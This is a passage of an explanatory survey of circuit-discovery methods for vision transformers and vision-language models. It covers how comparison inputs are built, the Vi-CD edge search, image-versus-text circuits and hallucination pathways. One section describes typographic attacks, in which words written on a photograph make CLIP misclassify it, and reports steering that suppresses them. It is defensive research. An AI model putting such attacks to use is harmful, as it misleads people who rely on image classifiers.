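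In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, their later work on Universal Circuits, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues extended cross-layer transcoders to span two vision models as well as layers. For each pair of models, they found circuits for the image classes and kept the features that occurred in both models' circuits. A few hundred of these shared features were enough to recover 89 to 98 per cent of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features were available to both models, but only one model's circuits used them. They also transferred a class from one model to the other without further training the receiving model.

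This is stronger support for universality than the anecdotal evidence of 2020, because it concerns circuits as well as single features. However, the percentages compare the shared features with the full circuits, not with the original models, and training one set of features on both models may also favour common descriptions. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* found less uniformity in how language models compare numbers. Qwen models of different sizes used similar, localised attention heads, but in other model families the relevant information appeared earlier and was spread over more components. Both results could be right, because that work traced components, and models might share features even if they distribute the work differently among their heads.

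### How a unit gets its name

Researchers name an attention head in a task circuit for where it attends and what it writes, as with the name movers. They usually name a text feature based on passages that activate it strongly and the words it makes more or less likely. Features near the input often respond to a particular word, and those near the output often make a particular word more likely. Features in between are more abstract and take more work to label.

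Researchers can check such labels for addition features by plotting a feature's response to every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues had first looked at ordinary text and labelled one feature as standing for sums that end in 5. The complete plot showed that it responds to a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9. They had missed this because, in the passages they read, the text that followed always fitted both descriptions. Most features don't have a complete plot that could expose such a mistake.

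Labels can also be too broad. Twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" had no single active feature in common, so "say 'during'" names a group of features that people assembled. Some groups are even looser. For example, the one labelled "Michael Jordan" includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues fix the names and groups before measuring the effects of changing the features, to guard against choosing labels that suit the results.

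Image features don't come with text, so researchers interpret them by looking at the pictures that activate them most. Each picture contains many things, and the top pictures alone may not show which one the feature responds to. In the circuits for digital watches, Anani and colleagues found channels that respond mostly to hands and wrists. Someone who saw only photographs of watches on wrists could easily mistake these channels for watch detectors. Kim and colleagues found that features were much easier to label when they also displayed the patch with the highest activation and the class with the strongest response. They labelled about 6,600 features this way. In a blind comparison, both the team and 16 people from outside the field rated features as easier to interpret than neurons at every layer.

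Researchers can instead optimise a picture from scratch to activate the unit, as they did with the curve detectors. If only the wrist matters, adding a watch would not increase the activation, so the picture need not include one. But the result is an extreme case and does not show the weak responses that made up most of the curve detector's activity. If the unit is polysemantic, the picture may show only one of its meanings or a mixture of several.

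A correct description of what a feature detects in an image can still leave out a condition that comes from how the model is built. One first-layer feature that Kim and colleagues examined detects L-shaped corners only when they lie neatly within the grid of patches. It does not respond when the same corner falls across several patches.

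## Making the comparison input for an image

In the sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues replaced the repeated name with a different one. A zebra in a photograph is harder to replace because it covers many patches, most of which also contain some grass. A researcher has to decide which pixels belong to the zebra and what to put in their place. The model processes the replacement as part of the picture, so if the result looks like nothing in the training data, the model's score may change because of the odd replacement rather than the missing zebra.

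In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how widely the evidence in a picture is spread. They blurred photographs, darkened them or added noise until models that answer questions about pictures failed on questions they had previously answered correctly. Then they restored the original activations of a few image tokens at a time, starting with those that a gradient estimate ranked highest. In the four models with a separate image encoder, restoring 12 to 23 tokens recovered half as many correct answers as restoring every image token. Restoring tokens in random order took four to fifteen times as many to reach the same level. Restoring one token is therefore rarely enough, although some tokens matter far more than others.

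### Painting over the object

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so the simplest replacement is a fixed colour, usually black or the average colour of the data. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph and ran ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on the result. It classified the picture as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. It made such errors even when the black patches covered the least important parts. When they blacked out a random half of each of many ImageNet photographs, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

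The black squares are evidence in their own right, and Jain and colleagues call the resulting distortion missingness bias. One measure of it compares how often the model predicts each class before and after the change:

bias = D_KL(class shares on altered pictures ‖ class shares on original pictures)

The bias is zero if each class's share of the predictions stays the same, and large if the predictions drift towards particular classes. In a circuit search, activations from the blacked-out flatworm image would reflect both the loss of the worm and the addition of something like a crossword puzzle. An edge could then seem important because it responds to the puzzle.

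*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a less obvious mistake than "crossword puzzle". A vision transformer trained on brain scans correctly predicted "tumor", but switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant parts of the scan, even though the tumour was still visible. Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias by training a small linear correction on the model's outputs. This helps methods that need only the outputs, but it doesn't change the internal activations, which a circuit search copies. Jain and colleagues found that retraining ResNet-50 on pictures with missing patches also helps, but this produces a different network from the one the researcher wanted to explain.

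Results also depend on the fill colour. Jain and colleagues tested eight colours with LIME, which scores regions of a picture by covering them. For ResNet-50, the explanations from different colours agreed little more than random ones did. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) found that the ranking of several explanation methods changed when the average colour was used instead of a blur. A check on the same 120 pictures showed that the replacement caused this change, not the choice of pictures, but nearly all the differences between methods under the average colour were small enough to be chance.

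A vision transformer takes a set of tokens, so a researcher can leave some out instead of using a fill colour. When Jain and colleagues did this with the flatworm image, a small vision transformer still classified it as "flatworm" or, at worst, "sea slug". *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also recommends discarding tokens rather than blacking them out, blurring them or adding noise. But discarding tokens doesn't provide a comparison input for a circuit, because activation patching needs a replacement for every activation and a discarded token produces none. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) keeps the tokens and blocks attention to them, on the grounds that even black pixels carry information. The blocked positions still start from the original patches, however, so their activations would still contain information about the zebra.

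### Noise and blur

Gaussian noise consists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, which are added to the pixels or to the vectors that represent the patches. This requires no outline of the object and leaves every position in place. The technique comes from language models. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), adding noise to the second "John" cut the average probability of the right name from 0.481 to 0.129. Noise makes the right answer less likely but doesn't introduce another one. Swapping the names instead gives an ordinary sentence with its own right answer, which can serve as the original sentence's wrong answer in the logit difference.

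Researchers often add noise to the whole image. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for instance, adds it to all the visual tokens. This removes the zebra along with the grass, the light and everything else that makes the input a photograph. A search would then also keep the parts of the model needed to process any photograph, much as zero ablation on the Mary and John sentences also keeps the parts that predict a name of any kind.

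Blur is gentler, but it can leave the object's outline and colours, which are some of the evidence the model uses to recognise it. The pairs that Bhutani and colleagues made line up exactly because both pictures come from one photograph. They isolate what the model loses when a picture is hard to make out, which is a different question from how it recognises a zebra. The method also needs a clean original. Bhutani and colleagues had 543 photographs taken in real low light, but they couldn't restore activations in any of them because there were no matching pictures taken in good light.

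The choice of replacement doesn't always matter much. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced whole pictures with random pixels, plain black or white, and restored the original activations at the text positions in every layer. The model's accuracy on questions about where things are or how they relate was between 94.7 and 96.7 per cent with all three replacements. For recognising things, it was 81.9 per cent with noise and 91.7 per cent with black or white. This experiment tests whether the text positions hold enough information to answer without the picture, so unlike a search for the zebra circuit, it doesn't need a replacement that removes one object and nothing else.

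### Two photographs that differ in one respect

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, looked for something closer to swapping a name. Their method, NOTICE, pairs real photographs whose labels differ in one respect. For example, it pairs a picture labelled "puppy, lying, grass" with one labelled "goat, lying, grass". Other pairs show faces with different expressions, or the same kind of object in different states, such as a modern and an ancient building. The model has to choose between two answers, such as whether a person feels happy or angry, so there is a specific wrong answer to compare with the right one.

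They tested two models that answer questions about pictures, BLIP and LLaVA. They ran each model on the goat picture, copied in one activation from the run on the puppy picture, and measured how far the answer moved back towards "puppy". Wang and colleagues patched in the opposite direction, putting comparison activations into the original run. The BLIP experiments used only questions the model answered exactly right, which were just 16.1 per cent of those about subjects, verbs and objects, so the results on that dataset describe a minority of cases.

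The two kinds of comparison led to different conclusions about the same models. With matched pairs, the MLP blocks in the early and middle layers had the largest effects, whereas with Gaussian noise only the last MLP layers stood out. Someone who used only noise would therefore have studied different layers. Golovanevsky and colleagues trust the matched pairs more because word swaps in the question gave a similar pattern, and because earlier research on language models had also found the middle layers important. That argument is plausible but indirect, since nobody knows which layers actually matter in BLIP.

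The pairs also helped identify attention heads with describable roles. When BLIP processes a noun in the question, one head in layer 3 attends to the patches that show what the noun names, and one in layer 5 attends away from them.

Matched pairs require images with detailed labels, and even those labels don't cover everything in the picture. The goat lies in a different meadow, with a different pose and sky. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that image encoders tolerate such changes. Their set-up also makes the mismatch less harmful, because they swap activations at the words of the question, which is the same for both pictures. A pure image classifier has no words, and swapping activations between its patches could replace those for a puppy's ear with those for a piece of sky.

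Golovanevsky and colleagues also made comparison images by editing with the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example turning a man sitting on sand into a man sitting on a chair. The patching results closely resembled those from the real pairs, although some edits left faults such as extra fingers.

### Cutting the object out

Inpainting removes an object from a photograph and uses a second model to fill the hole with plausible surroundings. If it works, the original and edited pictures have the same background, light and camera angle, and their patches line up. But the fill is the second model's prediction of what was behind the object, so the results depend on which inpainting model is used. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* leaves inpainting out of its comparison of methods for this reason.

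Filling the gap left by a removed object well takes a lot of checking. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, removed objects one at a time from 307 scenes to see how people's and models' descriptions changed. They used a recent image generator because older inpainting models often left visible traces. They also discarded any object that covered more than 30 per cent of the picture, because the generator tended to add made-up content when filling large holes. Fourteen people then checked that the objects were gone. This size limit would rule out many photographs in ImageNet, where one large object often fills the frame.

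*ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) automated the process for ImageNet in four steps. The method was meant to train better classifiers by pasting objects onto new backgrounds, but the emptied backgrounds also turned out to be useful for finding circuits.

1. A segmentation model outlines the object from a text prompt that names its class and a broader category, such as "sorrel" and "horse". Prompts with still broader names can add up to two more outlines.
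2. An object-removal model fills each outlined area.
3. Six trained classifiers judge the results, and the outline with the best score wins.
4. Backgrounds that are at least 80 per cent filled in are thrown away, which removes a tenth of them.

The score in the third step is

log p(class | object alone) + log(1 − p(class | filled background)) + a term for size

where p is the average probability that the six classifiers give to the right class. The second term tests directly for what a comparison input needs, because it is high only if the classifiers no longer find the class in the background. It selects the best of at most three candidates, however, so a poor one can still win.

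### The Vi-CD graph

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) used these pictures to search for circuits of edges in vision transformers. Their method, Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), adapts ACDC's edge-by-edge search to images. They applied it to ViT-B, a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet pictures, and to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. OpenCLIP classifies a picture by comparing its vector with vectors for the class names.

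The nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the logits. To keep the search manageable, all the heads in a layer share one input node, so each earlier component has a single edge to that node instead of a separate edge to each head. Each head still has its own outgoing edges. ViT-B has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, and its graph has about 2,000 edges with the shared nodes. It would have about 11,600 if every head had its own input, and about 32,500 if each head's queries, keys and values also had separate inputs.

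This saves much computation but makes the circuit less informative. An edge into the attention-input node of layer 7 shows that some head in that layer uses the information, but not which head, or whether the information affects where the head attends or what it copies. Much of the explanation for the Mary and John sentences depended on that difference. Each node also covers all patches, so the circuit doesn't show where in the picture the information came from.

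To test a candidate circuit, Vi-CD computes the input to each node v as

input(v) = Σᵤ [ iᵤᵥ rᵤ(x) + (1 − iᵤᵥ) rᵤ(x̃) ]

Here x is the original picture, x̃ is the inpainted one, and rᵤ is what an earlier node u adds to the residual stream. The switch iᵤᵥ is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. So edges in the circuit carry activations from the picture with the zebra, and all other edges carry activations from the picture without it.

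Suppose three earlier nodes contribute 5, 2 and 1 to an MLP block on the original picture, and 1, 2 and 0 on the inpainted one. (Real contributions are vectors, but single numbers show the idea.) In the full model, the block receives 5 + 2 + 1 = 8. If the circuit keeps only the first edge, the block receives 5 + 2 + 0 = 7. Leaving out the second edge doesn't change the total, because its contribution is the same with or without the zebra.

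### Choosing which edges to keep

For each class, Żukowska and colleagues took 128 ImageNet photographs that the model classified correctly, each with its inpainted partner. The search deletes an edge if doing so barely changes the logit of the target class, a measure they call the target logit difference. Unlike the measure used for "Mary" and "John", it doesn't subtract the logit of a second answer, because a photograph of empty grassland doesn't belong to any particular rival class. They set the threshold for deletion separately for each class, aiming for the smallest circuit that kept more than 80 per cent of the model's performance.

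ACDC normally uses KL divergence over the model's whole output. Żukowska and colleagues give two reasons for using the target logit instead: it is a single number tied directly to the classification decision, and most vision classifiers don't have a fixed vocabulary of tokens over which to compare distributions. The second reason applies better to OpenCLIP, whose classes are whatever names someone supplies, than to ViT-B, which always chooses from the same 1,000. Even for ViT-B, though, ACDC with KL divergence would tend to keep edges that only change the order of the other 999 classes, and those edges have little to do with recognising a zebra.

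They then judged the finished circuits by a different measure, the percentage of pictures of the target class that the circuit classifies correctly.

### Small circuits, with the background supplied

On ViT-B, the circuits kept almost all the accuracy with fewer than 10 per cent of the edges, or roughly 200 of the 2,000. Żukowska and colleagues ran the two gradient-based methods, EAP and EAP-IG, on the same graph. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges to reach similar accuracy, and using 3, 5 or 10 gradient steps made little difference. EAP was barely better than deleting edges at random. The methods ranked in the same order on OpenCLIP.

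This looks worse for the gradient methods than most results on text. One cause may be noisy gradients, which Kim and colleagues had to correct for in vision transformers. But part of the gap probably has nothing to do with images, because EAP-IG also needed many more edges than ACDC in the language models studied in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Vi-CD is slower than the gradient methods because it has to test each edge at least once. Żukowska and colleagues call this slowness the main obstacle to using it on the largest models.

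Each accuracy test uses pictures of only one class, so a circuit could score well by always giving that class as its answer. The same doubt applies to the accuracy of Anani and colleagues' certified circuits. Żukowska and colleagues have some evidence that their circuits do more than this. When they joined the circuits for two classes, the combined circuit could tell pictures of the two apart without further training. When they searched directly for circuits that separate two classes, most of the edges they found also appeared in the circuits for both individual classes.

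The other qualification is that the inpainted picture lacks the zebra but still shows the savannah, which ViT-B may well use as a clue. Nauen and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers do worse when an object appears on a background from another class, and that training on mixed backgrounds narrows the gap. In a Vi-CD test, the 90 per cent of edges outside the circuit carry activations from the inpainted picture, so the search can drop the edges that carry the background clue and the model will still receive it.

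Żukowska and colleagues chose inpainting because they wanted circuits for objects rather than for backgrounds. The choice is sensible for studying how the model uses the zebra itself, but the resulting circuit doesn't explain the whole classification. To find out whether a model relies on backgrounds, a researcher would need the opposite comparison, with the zebra left in place and the savannah replaced.

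### How much repeated searches agree

Żukowska and colleagues ran the search 20 times for each class, with a different sample of 128 photographs each time. They compared the resulting circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Most values were between 0.6 and 0.8, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 75 to 89 per cent of their edges. Two random selections of a tenth of the graph's edges would have a similarity of about 0.05.

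Circuits for related classes also resembled each other. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many edges, and the circuit for revolvers was most similar to those for rifles and assault rifles.

Żukowska and colleagues take the differences between runs as a sign of real redundancy in the model, which may have several overlapping subgraphs that can each perform the task. Sampling also seems to explain part of the differences, since agreement between runs rose steadily as they increased the number of photographs from 8 to 128, and it might rise further with more. They also point out that one early choice between two similar edges can affect many later choices. Edges that start at attention heads varied the most.

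### Suppressing the circuit for misleading text

If someone writes "orange" across a photograph of a dog, CLIP may classify the picture as an orange. This is called a typographic attack, and it is almost ideal for activation patching. The researcher adds the text to an existing photograph, so the two versions are identical except for the text, and nobody has to guess what was behind it. The picture with text is the original, and the photograph without it is the comparison input.

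Żukowska and colleagues searched OpenCLIP for the circuits behind 13 words that worked well as attacks. They then tried to stop each attack by steering, which means changing activations while the model runs. For each component in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its normalised activations with and without text. This gives a direction v at every patch. If h is the component's output at a patch, steering changes it to

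h − α · ReLU(c) · v, where c = (h · v) / ‖v‖²

The number c measures how much of the text direction is in h. If c is negative, the ReLU leaves h unchanged. Otherwise, α sets how much of the text direction the formula removes from h, and α = 1 removes all of it.

The table gives averages for three ways of placing the text. An attack succeeds if the model's first choice is the written word.

| | Large text | Many small texts | Text around the border |
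|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, before | 39.1% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| Attack success, after | 2.8% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Accuracy with text, before | 34.7% | 34.7% | 34.4% |
| Accuracy with text, after | 50.0% | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Accuracy on clean pictures, before | 57.0% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Accuracy on clean pictures, after | 55.8% | 55.7% | 49.9% |

Żukowska and colleagues chose the strength α at which attack success had dropped by 90 per cent, so that drop is less of a discovery than it looks. They found that, at this strength, accuracy on clean pictures fell by little more than one percentage point for large and small text, but by about seven points for text around the border.

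Control experiments with other edges show that the choice of circuit matters. Steering the same number of random edges reduced attacks by a smaller amount and less reliably. Steering only edges outside the circuit did not reduce attacks until it had badly damaged the model's general performance, and at some settings it made attacks more common.

The difference was smaller in a second experiment, in which OpenCLIP had to find the right caption for a harmless picture among captions with added words for weapons. Without steering, it chose a manipulated caption 11.7 per cent of the time. Steering the circuits for three kinds of gun lowered this to about 5 per cent, but steering random edges also lowered it, to about 9 per cent. Roughly two-fifths of the improvement therefore didn't depend on finding the right edges.

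The experiments are good evidence that the circuits carry information about the text and that OpenCLIP uses it. Żukowska and colleagues go further and say that the circuits capture "genuine mechanisms". But steering can't show that a circuit is the only one, and the figures for each word are averages over 20 circuits. Steering also doesn't show that the circuit is complete. Even with attacks almost eliminated, accuracy on pictures with large text was 5.8 points lower than on clean pictures under the same steering. Steering only the edges into early layers also reduced attacks substantially, so the later part of the circuit could contain mistakes that this test would not reveal.

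## Models that take both images and text

A vision-language model takes a picture and some text, usually a question about the picture, and answers in words. Researchers can therefore still measure a logit difference between two words, as they do in language models. The input is more difficult, because they still have to find a good comparison picture and also have to know where in the network the picture's information is, which depends on the model's design.

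### How a picture enters the language model

Most current models have what Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, call an adapter architecture. An image encoder, typically a vision transformer, turns each patch into a vector. A small network called a projector then converts these vectors to the format of the language model's token embeddings. If p₁ to pₙ are the patch vectors, W is the projector (a single matrix in the simplest case) and e₁ to eₘ are the embeddings of the question's words, the language model receives the sequence

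W p₁, …, W pₙ, e₁, …, eₘ

From there on, the attention heads and MLP blocks process image tokens in the same way as word tokens. The picture usually comes first, and each position can attend only to earlier ones. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that the image tokens therefore can't contain information about the question. If a street scene shows a red traffic light and a yellow car, its image tokens are the same whether the question is about the light or the car, so the model has to select the relevant object at later positions.

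In Llama 3.2 Vision, 8 of the 40 layers are cross-attention layers, in which the text positions supply the queries and the image encoder's vectors supply the keys and values. The residual stream contains no image tokens.

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* concludes that language-model methods carry over with moderate adjustments, particularly where a model treats visual and textual inputs alike. Models with the adapter design fit this description well, since a researcher can replace the states at the image positions in any layer, just as with words. Models with cross-attention have no image positions, so the researcher has to replace either the vectors that the cross-attention layers attend to or the outputs of those layers. Other designs also exist, and Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, compared eleven models that take in images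 in eight different ways.

| How the picture enters | Example | What a researcher can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Patch vectors through a projector | LLaVA-1.5 | States at the image positions, one per patch |
| A fixed set of summary vectors | InstructBLIP | States at the image positions, which no longer match single patches |
| Raw patches, with no encoder | Fuyu | States at the image positions, but only inside the language model |
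| Codes from a fixed visual vocabulary | Emu3 | The image tokens themselves, as with words |
| Cross-attention | Llama 3.2 Vision | The encoder's vectors, or the outputs of the cross-attention layers |

Even in the adapter design, the original and comparison pictures must produce the same number of tokens. Some Qwen models vary that number with the size of the picture, so Bhutani and colleagues gave both pictures in a pair the same pixel budget. The model's preprocessing can also undo the researcher's change to a picture. Three of the models that Vankadaru and DuTell tested shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels across, which removes most of the blur or noise in a full-size photograph. When they degraded the full-size pictures, the estimated influence of clarity on these models' answers was about zero. It rose to about 0.3 on their scale, among the highest values in the study, when they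 applied the same blur and noise after shrinking.

### The same task as a picture and as text

Vision-language models tend to do better when a task is given as text rather than as an image. For example, they count the bananas in a list of words more accurately than the bananas in a picture. To find out why, Nikankin and colleagues built five tasks with matching text and image versions: counting objects, adding or subtracting two numbers, naming the colour of an object at a given place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. They looked for a circuit for each version in Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B.

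The nodes were attention heads and single MLP neurons, each at a particular position. Nikankin and colleagues scored them with a node version of EAP-IG, using five gradient steps. The comparison input was a random prompt from the same task with a different answer. They kept the smallest set of top-scoring nodes with a faithfulness above 80 per cent. This set averaged 7 per cent of the nodes for text and 15 per cent for pictures.

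They attribute the larger image circuits to the greater number of image tokens. The comparison pictures may also have made the circuits larger. A random photograph of another landmark differs from the original in every patch, so the search can't separate the landmark from the sky as well as it could with an inpainted picture.

To compare the circuits, they split each into three parts: the data positions (the picture or the text that replaces it), the query positions (the question) and the last position, where the model produces its answer. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, rescaled so that 0 is the overlap of random circuits and 100 per cent is a perfect match. They also swapped parts between circuits. For instance, they put the query part of the image circuit into the text circuit and measured how faithful the result was on the text task.

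| Part of the circuit | Average overlap | Faithfulness after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Near 0 | As low as with random nodes |
| Query | 12% | Little changed |
| Last position | 38% | Little changed |

Low overlap is weak evidence that the model has separate mechanisms for reading the same question after a picture and after a text, since repeated searches on one task in GPT-2 also returned circuits with few edges in common. The swap is more informative because it tests what the nodes do, and by that test the query parts are interchangeable but the data parts are not. An image patch has no counterpart among the words, so when swapping the data parts, Nikankin and colleagues ignored positions and let each node act on all the data tokens. The data swap failed even though this change should, if anything, have made it easier.

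Nikankin and colleagues then examined the data tokens. Layer by layer, the image tokens grow more similar to the tokens of the matching text, but they become highly similar only after later positions have already collected information from them. The researchers therefore tried back-patching. They ran the model once, recorded the image tokens' states in a late layer, and ran it again with those states inserted into an early layer. This raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32 per cent of the gap to accuracy on text. The gains ranged from 17.8 points for Pixtral on the mood task to 0.3 for Qwen on facts.

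Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, which could help by itself. As a check, they also back-patched the text versions, and the gain was smaller in about 79 per cent of cases. This supports their explanation, but they tried many pairs of layers and reported the best result, which tends to inflate the gain.

A later experiment seems to contradict the idea that image tokens improve with depth. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) copied states in the other direction, moving PaliGemma 3B's image-token states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. The output hardly changed, with an average KL divergence of 0.20, compared with 34.23 when they did the same to the text tokens. They conclude that image tokens change little or not at all across layers, in which case late states would add little to an early layer.

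But the output would also stay the same if the model had already extracted the information it needed from the image tokens by layer 15. Patching the same states into the middle layers had a larger effect, 0.89, which fits this explanation. However, Shanbhag and colleagues found that attention to the image tokens peaked at layer 16, so the model may still be using them there. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

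### Components behind hallucinated objects

A vision-language model may wrongly identify a fork in a picture of a dinner table because forks are common on dinner tables. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* looks for the components behind such mistakes in five models from four families: Qwen3-VL, LLaVA, Llama 3.2 Vision and two sizes of InternVL3. The families take in images differently, so the researchers wrote separate patching code for each.

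The questions come from POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. The study uses its hardest version, which asks about absent objects that often occur alongside the ones in the picture. For each question, the researchers ran the model normally, then again with strong noise on all the visual tokens, which reduced accuracy to chance. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one component, an attention layer or an MLP block, to its value from the normal run. The component's indirect effect is

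IE = Δ(noise, component restored) − Δ(noise)

where Δ is the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer. The researchers divided each effect by the total effect of the noise and compared questions that the model answered correctly with questions on which it hallucinated. Components with a clearly larger effect on correct answers form what they call the grounding pathway, and those with a clearly larger effect on hallucinations form the hallucination pathway. These pathways are sets of components, without the edges that a search like ACDC returns.

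Each model had 26 to 48 such components. Grounding components were mostly in the middle and late layers, and hallucination components were mostly in the early layers and at both ends of the network. The models shared this rough layout, but their layer-by-layer profiles correlated weakly, even between the two sizes of InternVL3.

Both pathways were highly redundant. Restoring a whole pathway at once had, on average, only 32 per cent of the summed effects of restoring its components separately. The grounding components pushed towards the right answer on questions the model got right, but towards the wrong answer when it hallucinated. The researchers take this to mean that the components' representations had come to reflect the model's expectations instead of the picture.

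The researchers note that restoring a component pulls the output towards the normal run's answer, and this alone may explain the change of sign. Suppose Δ is +4 in the normal run on one question and −2 on another that the model gets wrong, and noise brings both to 0. Restoring a component that passes on a quarter of whatever the normal run computed would then change Δ by +1 on the first question and −0.5 on the second, although the component does the same thing both times.

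The suppression experiments are stronger evidence. Scaling down the outputs of the hallucination components cut hallucinations by 40 to 76 per cent, depending on the model, and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. In LLaVA, suppressing all 30 of these components lowered accuracy by nine points, so the researchers suppressed only the ten strongest, which reduced hallucinations from 5 to 3 per cent. Setting the grounding components to zero reduced accuracy to chance in every model.

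Part of the improvement may come from the models answering "no" more often in general. Where false "yes" answers fell but accuracy did not rise, false "no" answers must have become more common, because accuracy counts both kinds of mistake. The same suppression reduced errors about relations between objects by 36 to 47 per cent in three of the models, but it reduced errors about attributes such as colour in only two.

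Suppressing randomly chosen components did not reduce hallucinations. How much such a control shows depends on how many random sets the researchers draw. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) demonstrates this for attention heads in Qwen3-VL 8B. Kadir and Sonntag ranked heads in 12 ways by how much they attend to the part of a picture that a question is about, and took the top 100 each time. When they forced these heads to attend to a chosen region, no set steered the answer better than random heads from the same layers. Single random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, so the conclusion of a study with only one random set would have depended heavily on which set it drew. However, when they blocked the heads from attending to the picture, two of the 12 sets did more damage than any of 250 random sets, which shows that the model relied on the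 heads in those two sets.

### When the question's tokens are sufficient

Information from the image can reach the answer by two routes. The last token can attend to the image tokens directly, or the question's tokens can collect the information first and pass it on. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* tests which route the information takes in Qwen3-VL 4B on three tasks: recognising an object, locating it in the image, and locating it relative to another object.

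The researchers used pairs of pictures with the same question but different answers. They ran the model on the first picture and replaced the states of the question's tokens, in every layer, with those from a run on the second. The image tokens still described the first picture, so the model had conflicting information about the answer. In their experiment with random pixels, described earlier, only the question's tokens carried information from the real picture. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the information in the question's tokens in each experiment.

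| Task | Pictures | Conflicting picture present | Picture replaced by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawn shapes | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Recognition | Photographs | 3.3% | 81.9% |
| Position | Drawn shapes | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Position | Photographs | 89.9% | 95.8% |
| Relation | Drawn shapes | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Relation | Photographs | 91.4% | 94.9% |

For recognition, the question's tokens are sufficient when the rest of the model is given a noise image, but they have almost no effect when it is given a real image of a different object. They contain the object's identity, but the model follows the image tokens when the two conflict. A circuit search that used noise as its comparison input could therefore find the route through the question and miss the one the model normally takes. A claim that part of a vision-language model is sufficient must state what the rest of the model was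 given. The effects in the hallucination study, for example, all come from runs on noise.

The choice of score matters too. With noise and drawn shapes, the position task has a perfect score in the table because the researchers compared only the four permitted answers (top, bottom, left and right) and took the most probable. The model's most probable answer overall was "center" in 399 of 400 cases. When the researchers measured how far the probability of the right answer had recovered, the score was 0.08 out of 1.

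When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the picture, recognition did not get worse, although the patching experiment shows that the model normally uses this route. The model presumably used the question's tokens instead, much as the backup name movers take over in GPT-2 small, but with almost no loss of accuracy. LLaVA-1.5 is less flexible. Stopping its question tokens from attending to the picture cut its accuracy at recognising drawn shapes from 100 to 24.5 per cent, the same as with no picture, even though patching had indicated that it uses the direct route from the picture to the last token for that task.

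The wording of the task can also change the route information takes through the model. When the prompt listed the possible answers, Qwen used the question's tokens much more for recognition. Simple paraphrases did not have this effect.

### Reading out an answer and recovering lost information

A part of the model can contain the right answer even if intervening there would not correct a wrong one. Bhutani and colleagues tested this with their pairs of clear and degraded photographs. In seven models, they restored all the image tokens one layer at a time, at different depths. Restoring them in an early layer corrected nearly all the mistakes caused by the degradation, but restoring them in the last layers tested corrected at most 2 per cent.

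The repair limit is the first layer at which restoring the image tokens is less than half as effective as restoring them at the input. On one benchmark, the limit was around layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 26 of 48 in Gemma 4. Restoring the text tokens that follow the image had almost no effect in early layers but was almost completely successful in the final layers.

The two curves overlap. For 1.3 to 4.4 layers, depending on the model, restoring either the image tokens or the text tokens is enough to recover most of the answers. This overlap explains why removing information and restoring it can identify different layers. If we write a layer's state as (image tokens, text tokens), damaging the image tokens in the clear run gives (degraded, clear). Restoring the text tokens in the degraded run gives the same state, so the two are the same experiment. Within the overlap, a researcher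 who damages the image tokens would conclude that the answer no longer depends on them, while one who restores them would find that they can still correct it.

In the five models where Bhutani and colleagues checked, simple classifiers could still recover the answer from internal states beyond the repair limit. Relying on such a classifier could therefore lead someone to choose a layer where no change to the image tokens would help. A better guide is to replace the image tokens of a clear run with those of a plain grey picture and find the layer from which most answers survive the swap. Using this method, Bhutani and colleagues predicted the repair limit of a model they had left out with an average error of 1.5 layers, compared with 3.7 layers when assuming the same relative depth for every model.

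Models often seem to hold readable information that they don't use. Veikherman and colleagues converted image-token states into scores for words and trained a classifier to judge from these scores whether the model had registered the relevant information. To judge whether it had registered that a traffic light was red, for example, the classifier used whether "red" outranked the other colours. They estimate that the necessary information was present in 84 per cent of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL's. Their lower bounds are 78 and 61 per cent, which allow for classifier mistakes under an assumption about how the classifier behaves on blurred or highlighted objects. Increasing attention to the object corrected errors with detectable evidence at twice the rate of errors without it, so some of this information is usable.

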